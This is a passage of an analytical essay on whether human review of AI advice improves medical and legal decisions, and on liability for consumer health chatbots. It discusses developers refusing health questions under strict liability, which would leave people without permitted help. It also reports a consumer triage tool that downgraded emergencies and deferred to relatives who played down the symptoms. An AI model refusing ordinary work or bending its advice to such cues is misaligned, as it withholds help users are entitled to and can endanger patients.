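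Some of the agreement with wrong advice is coincidence, because doctors make many of the same mistakes unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation but showed its suggestions in only about half of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The 17-point gap may be due to chance (P = 0.09). Overall, the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the suggestions shown and 62.3% without. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

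### Citations as reassurance

Showing professionals the basis for a recommendation is supposed to help them catch bad ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer. The rating step made them check the sources more than most clinics would require.

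Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, however, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so physicians may have switched more often in the second group because those questions were more confusing.

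Physicians often failed to notice when a passage concerned the right disease and the right drug but did not establish the answer. This is a problem for the FDA's fourth criterion, which relies largely on disclosure. Other kinds of explanation have also fallen short. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

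### When does review help?

Let a be the chance that the model's answer is right. A reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and turns a share o of its right answers into wrong ones. The share of right answers after review is

a·(1 − o) + (1 − a)·c

Review therefore raises accuracy only when

(1 − a)·c > a·o

Microsoft's MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on very hard cases. If a reviewer corrected 40% of the wrong answers from a model with that accuracy (c = 0.4) and spoiled 10% of the right ones (o = 0.1), both illustrative figures, she would correct 6.8% of all answers and spoil 8.3%, so accuracy would fall from 83% to 81.5%. The same reviewer would improve any model that is right less than 80% of the time, because review raises accuracy when the model's accuracy a is below c/(c + o).

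The requirement gets much harder to meet as models improve. If a model is right 83% of the time, the professional must correct its errors at nearly five times the rate at which she spoils its right answers. If it is right 99% of the time, she must correct its errors at 99 times that rate.

The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study can be used to estimate c and o for real physicians. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. When it was wrong, physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of 92 decisions (c = 0.34). When it was right, they gave a wrong final answer in 67 of 644 (o = 0.10), mostly because they stuck with their own first choice. Their final accuracy was 82.6%, far better than they managed alone but about five points below the AI's.

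In all 31 of those corrections, the physician had been right before seeing the AI's answer. In 44 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, the physician had also been wrong at first, and none of these physicians then found the right answer. A reviewer's value therefore depends on how much her mistakes differ from the model's. Here, c could not have exceeded 48/92, or 52%, even if no physician had given up a right answer after seeing the AI's.

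Accuracy isn't all that matters, because some errors are worse than others. A doctor who overrules a correct recommendation may only order an unnecessary test, while one who catches a double dose of a blood thinner may prevent a haemorrhage. In the 83% example, review is still worthwhile if the average error the reviewer catches would have done more than 1.22 times as much harm as the average error she introduces. For the dermatology physicians, the ratio would have to exceed 2.2. For this reason, hospitals could reasonably keep human review of prescriptions but drop it for appointment letters.

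### From 106 experiments to the trials of 2026

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. One possible explanation in the paper is that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. The paper cites an earlier set of experiments that used the same interface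 and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. Two of those tasks are in the first rows of the table, and the other rows come from medical trials.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases, 2024 | 74% | about 90% | 76% |
| Dermatology questions, 2026 | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

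*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 medical trial of 50 US physicians, half of whom had GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored two points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Later trials have found larger gains over unaided doctors, but doctors with AI have still struggled to outperform the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025) compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. According to *AI Consilium*, both were better than conventional resources, but the collaboration again showed no automatic advantage over the AI alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. They changed a wrong diagnosis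 to the right one in 9.1% of the readings and ended up correct in 91.3%, while the AI prediction on their screens was correct in 97.7%.

Newer models have since overtaken those used in most of these trials. The MAI-DxO study in *Science* suggests how large the gap between a reviewer and a model may now be. MAI-DxO asks for information about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, had described this approach. Physicians solved 36% of the very hard cases with reference materials and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

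Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians in a simulation, not with teams of specialists. The simulation didn't test what a physician would add by reviewing the system's answers, but a physician who solves about a third of such cases has little basis for overruling a system that solves five-sixths of them. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

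### Good advice that clinicians ignore

The rules that require human review mostly guard against people trusting AI too much, but too little trust may be as common in ordinary clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to use a medical records system with or without a language model that commented on their work. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients.

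Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An expert panel examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and rated the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

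The clinicians may have had reasons that didn't appear in the records, such as what a patient could afford. But radiologists showed the same reluctance in a more controlled setting. In a keynote summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one standard measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave its output too little weight.

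Evidence from real consultations is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers checked whether doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell from doctors' notes whether their patients had used the chatbot. The researchers take this as evidence against copying, but it could also mean that doctors paid little attention to the chatbot's reports.

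A warning to be sceptical of AI could therefore do harm where clinicians already ignore good advice. The warning may raise c in the formula, but it is likely to raise o as well.

### Dividing the work

The best result for people and AI together comes from a Swedish breast screening trial that did not ask anyone to check the AI's every answer. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each examination for cancer risk. One radiologist read most examinations, while two read those with the highest scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

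Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, the best sign of what a programme misses, were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier analysis, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it doesn't establish how much the remaining radiologist contributes.

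In this design the AI decides where people should concentrate, and people read the images themselves. Researchers have rarely tested anything like it. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gave people and AI separate parts of a task.

The condition for useful review helps explain why concentrating the reviewer's attention works. Suppose the model that is right 83% of the time is confident about 60% of cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and unsure about the rest, where it is right 65% of the time. The same reviewer lowers overall accuracy by 4.5 points when she reviews the confident cases and raises it by 3 points when she reviews the unsure ones. If she reviews only the unsure cases, accuracy rises to 86% and she does 40% of the work.

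Rajpurkar proposes much the same arrangement for radiology. The AI would read the cases it is confident about. Clinicians would read the rest and see the AI's output only when they were unsure. This depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. Chanda and colleagues doubt that language models can identify when people should distrust them, so a hospital would first have to test how well confidence predicts accuracy on its own cases.

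Another approach is to keep the doctor's and the AI's opinions separate and combine them afterwards. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI made different errors that tended to cancel out. A doctor who has already seen the AI's answer cannot give an independent opinion, which suggests that reliance rules should have her record her view first. But the evidence on order is mixed. A meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

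### Losing the skill to check

Using AI may also make a reviewer worse at the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

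All the doctors were experienced, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop. But the study was observational, and changes in the patient mix or the doctors' workload could account for some of it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive when they knew the AI was off.

If the drop is real, it weakens the case for review over time. A reviewer who starts with c = 0.4 and loses the same proportion of her ability would end up at about 0.32. With o unchanged at 0.1, the system accuracy above which her review does harm would fall from 80% to 76%. She would also be less able to do the work herself when the system failed.

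Evidence about trainees is thinner. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that students who rely on a model for answers may not learn to generate diagnoses themselves, but the warnings it cites come largely from opinion pieces and surveys. Hospitals could make doctors work some sessions without AI to keep their skills up. If the AI helps, though, patients in those sessions would get worse care for the possible benefit of later patients.

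### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who supervise automated systems they can't really control can end up taking the blame when those systems fail, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced over and the autopilot switched itself off. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

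A clinician who must approve risk scores she cannot check is in a similar position. A legal duty to review them would give the patient someone to sue without making the patient much safer.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of a human check can then make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and harder to hold the agency responsible. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the decision.

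For a hospital, that would mean measuring c and o for its own staff before counting their review as a safeguard. Colorado's new law forbids reviewers to default to a system's output, but it doesn't address whether they can tell a good output from a bad one. Tests with planted errors would provide some of the evidence Green wants.

### Can a better design rescue human review?

Defenders of human review can point out that many of the trials give reviewers unusually poor materials. A written case, for instance, contains only what its writer thought relevant, while a doctor at a bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that in a study of emergency patients, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, and physicians in 55%. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors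 at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the model relied on text alone, while clinicians also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Reviewers in practice may therefore catch errors that no reviewer of a written case could, though the Kenyan trial, with real patients, gives little support for that.

Better interfaces could also help. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a model that showed physicians how it had used its tools with one that showed only its reasoning. Physicians using the first model were less likely to trust wrong outputs or reject right ones, though they still did both. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should warn doctors when a search finds weak evidence and distinguish passages that prove an answer from those only related to it. Nobody has shown that these changes would raise c without also raising o.

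Trials in law are rarer, but one suggests that the choice of tool matters. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a general reasoning model, with a tool that retrieves legal sources, or without AI. Both kinds of AI improved the quality of the work. Students using the general model included some invented material of the kind that courts now fine lawyers for submitting, while those using the retrieval tool included about as little as students without AI. Practising lawyers might catch more of these errors, or they might miss more because they are in a hurry.

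Giving professionals more time to check is a more expensive remedy. In the Spanish simulation, AI assistance lengthened consultations by 10.7%. *AI Consilium* mentions a trial of treatment decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Time alone also doesn't seem to be enough. Qazi and colleagues gave their physicians more than 12 minutes per case, longer than many real appointments, and planted errors still misled many of them.

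The remaining arguments for keeping a professional don't depend on accuracy. A patient may be entitled to have someone explain a treatment and its risks before she agrees to it, and may want that person to be human. A doctor can lose her licence, answer questions in court and apologise. These reasons would justify a human decision-maker even if her review made the answers slightly worse, as long as patients knew about it.

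With Paxlovid and verapamil, software can look up the interaction more reliably than a tired pharmacist can remember it. That leaves the pharmacist with a different job from checking, which is to find out whether the patient can monitor her blood pressure at home, and whether she would rather take less verapamil for a few days or do without the antiviral.

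## What happens to people who rely on AI with no professional involved?

A pharmacist who dispenses Paxlovid can ask whether the patient takes verapamil, even if she sometimes misses a chatbot's mistake. When a patient asks the chatbot at home, nobody reviews the answer, and no regulator can see whether the patient acts on it.

### Who asks, and what else they could have done

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 people in February and March and found that about one in three US adults consult chatbots about health. In the past year, 29% had sought advice from AI about their physical health and 16% about their mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found in June that a quarter of adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms.

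Most of them want quick advice. Among the users KFF surveyed, 65% gave this as a major reason, while 19% said they couldn't afford to see a provider and 18% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. The last two groups probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the problem. The 19% who couldn't afford a provider make up about 6% of all US adults. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% named cost as a major reason. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that about three in ten users in a Gallup study didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit. That share is larger because the question was looser and included people who could have paid.

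KFF also found that 58% of those who consulted AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. About one US adult in eight therefore asked AI about a physical problem that year and did not follow up with a provider, though some of them had only minor problems such as a cold. Among those who consulted AI about their mental health, only 42% followed up with a professional.

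Evidence on legal questions is thinner, and the most informative survey is British. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the winter of 2025–26 for *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16% had used a chatbot for help with it, and only 6% of them relied on it alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (34% against 45%). Some used the chatbot to check up on their existing solicitor, as Graciela Dela Torre did in Chicago.

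Low-income Americans have fewer sources of advice besides AI. The Law Reporters' *Justice by Chatbot* cites an estimate by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, that they got inadequate help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems.

### What people get out of a good model

The largest randomised test of the public's use of chatbots for medical decisions shows that users can miss much of the benefit of a good answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Each person had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot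 based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

| Stage | Share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario, with no user | 94.9% on average |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

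The control group, which had no chatbot, named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases, more often than the chatbot users did. Both groups correctly judged what to do about 43% of the time, with no significant difference.

The first drop in the table comes from what users typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Wording also mattered. Two people described the same bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second drop comes from how users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, a third of which were right, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

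A model that scores 95% on complete descriptions may fall far below the accuracy threshold for people who can't check its answers if those people forget to mention that a symptom began suddenly. Tests without real users can hide this problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI models acting as patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases.

There are reasons to expect real patients using newer models to do better. The participants weren't ill, and a person with a terrible headache may describe it more fully than someone reading about one. The models tested date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what newer ones can do, but they doubt that higher test scores will mean better results for real users.

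### Models that ask the questions

Newer trials suggest that a chatbot does better when it asks about symptoms, as a doctor would, instead of waiting for the user to guess which ones matter. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, most of them describing real symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user first. The researchers counted a version as accurate if its five leading suggestions included the diagnosis that the user reported receiving from a health care provider. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average.

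In 517 of these conversations, the chatbot's list was also more accurate than lists that doctors drew up from the same transcripts. That comparison favors the chatbot, since the doctors could neither examine the patients nor ask them questions. The trial also had no group without AI. It didn't measure what people did with the five suggestions, and Bean's participants went wrong when choosing among suggestions.

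A more modest use of AI is to prepare people for a doctor's visit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, compared a plain chatbot with one that follows set steps, such as gathering context and drawing up questions for the clinician. Among people who completed a survey afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% for the plain one. Independent clinicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, also rated the structured version's preparation as more comprehensive. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. Again, there was no group without AI, and both trials used models well behind the best now available.

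When someone relies on a chatbot alone, its advice on whether to see a doctor may matter more than its diagnosis, because wrongly telling them to wait also keeps them from a professional who might have caught the mistake. Pew found that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The product rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, for instance by telling patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. When the message mentioned that friends or family were playing down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards waiting.

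*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in reply that part of the measured failure comes from how researchers set up such tests. That is plausible, because the model can't ask questions about a written case. It also means that neither the 52% nor a better score from another format measures how often real patients get the wrong advice.

### Can people tell when the answer is bad?

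Etkin and Joralemon claim that lay readers trust bad AI answers about as much as doctors' answers, based on a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. According to the preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), the researchers had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine site. Four physicians judged 44% of the AI's answers to be low in accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 lay participants then read samples of the doctors' answers and the AI's.

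When participants were asked whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. They said they would be likely to follow the low-accuracy AI answers, though they rated the accurate ones higher. The model was weak by current standards, and its answers averaged around 40 words. Longer answers give readers more to check but may also impress them more.

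People who say they intend to follow AI advice may not do so. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people reported having followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. In another experiment it cites, people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly, but this doesn't protect them when a wrong answer comes with a good-sounding reason.

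Users' satisfaction doesn't reveal much about whether the advice was good. Pew found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful, but patients' and clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated in Tan and colleagues' trial. A patient whose blood pressure happened not to fall would have no reason to rate ChatGPT's answer about verapamil poorly.

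### Suing the developer

The main US ruling so far on a chatbot developer's liability came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought over her son's death. In May 2025 a federal trial judge refused to dismiss the case and held that a chatbot can count as a product in claims about defective design. Etkin and Joralemon point out that the disclaimers in the company's terms of service did not prevent this classification. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so no other court has to follow the ruling. In August 2025 a family filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in San Francisco, *Raine v. OpenAI*, with similar product-liability claims.

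Both suits concern the deaths of teenagers who had confided in a chatbot. In a claim over a wrong fact, the design question would perhaps be easier. A plaintiff normally has to show a reasonable alternative design, and the Google trials come close to supplying one, since a chatbot that interviews the user can be the same model with different instructions. A patient who never mentioned verapamil could argue that the chatbot should have asked what else she was taking.

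Causation would be harder to prove. The company can reply that she might have taken the tablets anyway, and participants in Bean's study often ignored what the chatbot told them. She would also need a record of the conversation, and a doctor to testify that the combination, not the virus, caused her fall.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would remove some of these obstacles. It classes chatbots as consumer products and gives providers a "duty to ensure that use of their chatbots does not cause injury". Giella (2026) explains in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that a provider could be liable even if it took all reasonable care. The bill covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions, and businesses that distribute chatbots as well as developers. It also bars providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice. People harmed by a breach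 of the bill's specific requirements could recover lawyers' fees along with their losses.

The bill is at an early stage. A first committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and in mid-November it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Other states may see versions of it, because its text follows a model bill. The privacy group EPIC wrote that model with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

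The case for strict liability is that the developer can reduce errors and spread their cost over millions of users, while the patient can do neither. The case against it is that the patient controls what she types and what she does next, so a company that has to pay whenever use of its chatbot causes an injury is also insuring her against her own omissions.

### Would developers refuse to answer instead?

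Under strict liability, a company that pays for every bad answer and earns almost nothing from a good one has a reason to stop answering. This could bring back the restrictions on what models say that reliance rules are supposed to avoid, even if no legislature votes for them.

Suppose an answer about a drug interaction is worth $5 to the person asking, the developer earns 2 cents from it, and one answer in 1,000 causes harm averaging $2,000. On average, each answer does about $3 more good than harm. But if injured users recover even a tenth of their losses from the developer, it expects to pay 20 cents per answer, ten times what it earns. The developer would save money by refusing to answer, although the public would be worse off.

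Now suppose that looking up the drug's label costs half a cent per answer and cuts harmful answers to one in 10,000. If the law holds developers liable only for failing to adopt a reasonable alternative design, a developer that does the lookup owes nothing for the remaining errors. It has 1.5 cents left per answer, so it can keep answering. Under strict liability, it would still expect to pay 2 cents per answer in damages, so it would have to charge slightly more or refuse to answer. It could charge more, but 22% of US adults told Pew that they use chatbots for health partly because chatbots are cheap or free.

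So the objection is much stronger against strict liability than against a design-based rule. But under a design-based rule, the one person in 10,000 receives no compensation.

Congress faced the same choice over vaccines after lawsuits had helped drive manufacturers out of the market. In 1986 it created a fund that pays people for certain vaccine injuries without proof of fault, financed by a tax on each dose. A levy on chatbot companies could finance a similar fund for people harmed by bad advice. That fund would be harder to run, because the vaccine programme can presume that a vaccine caused an injury when particular symptoms follow within a set time, and harm from bad advice follows no such pattern.

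A company facing strict liability would probably refuse its riskiest users first, such as people who use illicit drugs, because they are already likely to die young and any of their families might sue. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, also by Etkin and Joralemon, describes people asking chatbots about mixing drugs, withdrawal and overdose because they feel too stigmatised to ask a clinician. Doctors may not prescribe heroin, but they may counsel patients who use it, and professional guidelines encourage them to. Etkin and Joralemon want chatbots to follow the same principle, and think blanket refusals send people to worse sources.

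The law would also affect patients in other states. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant who supports A5607, told Newsweek that companies "will build to the strictest standard rather than run fifty versions". Patients in Ohio would then benefit from New Jersey's law if companies met the standard by improving their answers, but if companies met it by refusing to answer, those patients would lose answers because of a law that Ohio voters had no say in.

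Companies have not retreated so far. The Petrie-Flom Center article reports that the share of AI answers to medical questions carrying a disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. But most of that period came before *Garcia*, and no court had yet made a chatbot company pay for an injury, so the drop is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a law like A5607.

### What a warning changes

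Warnings appeal to legislators and companies because they cost almost nothing and still let the chatbot answer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether better warnings would help. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", or a series of cards that described particular risks with examples. All the participants then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

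The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. Explaining why models make such mistakes had no clear further effect. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about AI gained some confidence from the cards, while those who knew less lost more trust and gained no confidence.

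Lower trust is useful if people were trusting AI too much, as those who understood it least probably were. It is harmful if it leads someone to ignore a correct warning to go to hospital. The experiment can't distinguish these effects because it measured attitudes, not decisions. It also required people to study each card for at least five seconds and rate its importance, which people don't normally do with the small print under a chat window. And since every group saw some warning, the experiment doesn't show whether the usual disclaimer has any effect.

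A warning about the particular answer, such as "Check with your pharmacist before combining these", at least gives the patient a specific step to take. But ChatGPT missed the interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil in 2023, so it would have had no basis for such a warning.

### Asking patients what the chatbot told them

Etkin and Joralemon's proposal that clinicians ask every patient about chatbot advice relies on ordinary malpractice law. Few doctors seem to ask today, so a patient would struggle to show that not asking fell below the standard of care. The argument gets stronger as it becomes common knowledge that patients use AI. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians already believed that most of their patients do.

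Doctors would probably learn a good deal by asking patients about their AI use. Etkin and Joralemon cite research on herbal and similar remedies which found that patients told their doctors about only a third of their use, often because nobody asked. Asking would also take fairly little time. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, spends 20 seconds asking each one, and spends two minutes on each of the third who say yes would need about 20 minutes a day, or roughly one more appointment. But if asking becomes a legal duty, a doctor who forgets may have to pay for a developer's mistake.

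People who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a doctor are the least likely to be asked the question, and others will be asked weeks after they stopped taking a drug. Pharmacists could ask too, since many people who skip the doctor still collect prescriptions. A chatbot can help when patients do make an appointment. The one that Tan and colleagues tested writes a summary for the visit. If the summary listed any medicine the patient had asked about stopping, the doctor would find out even if nobody remembered to bring it up.
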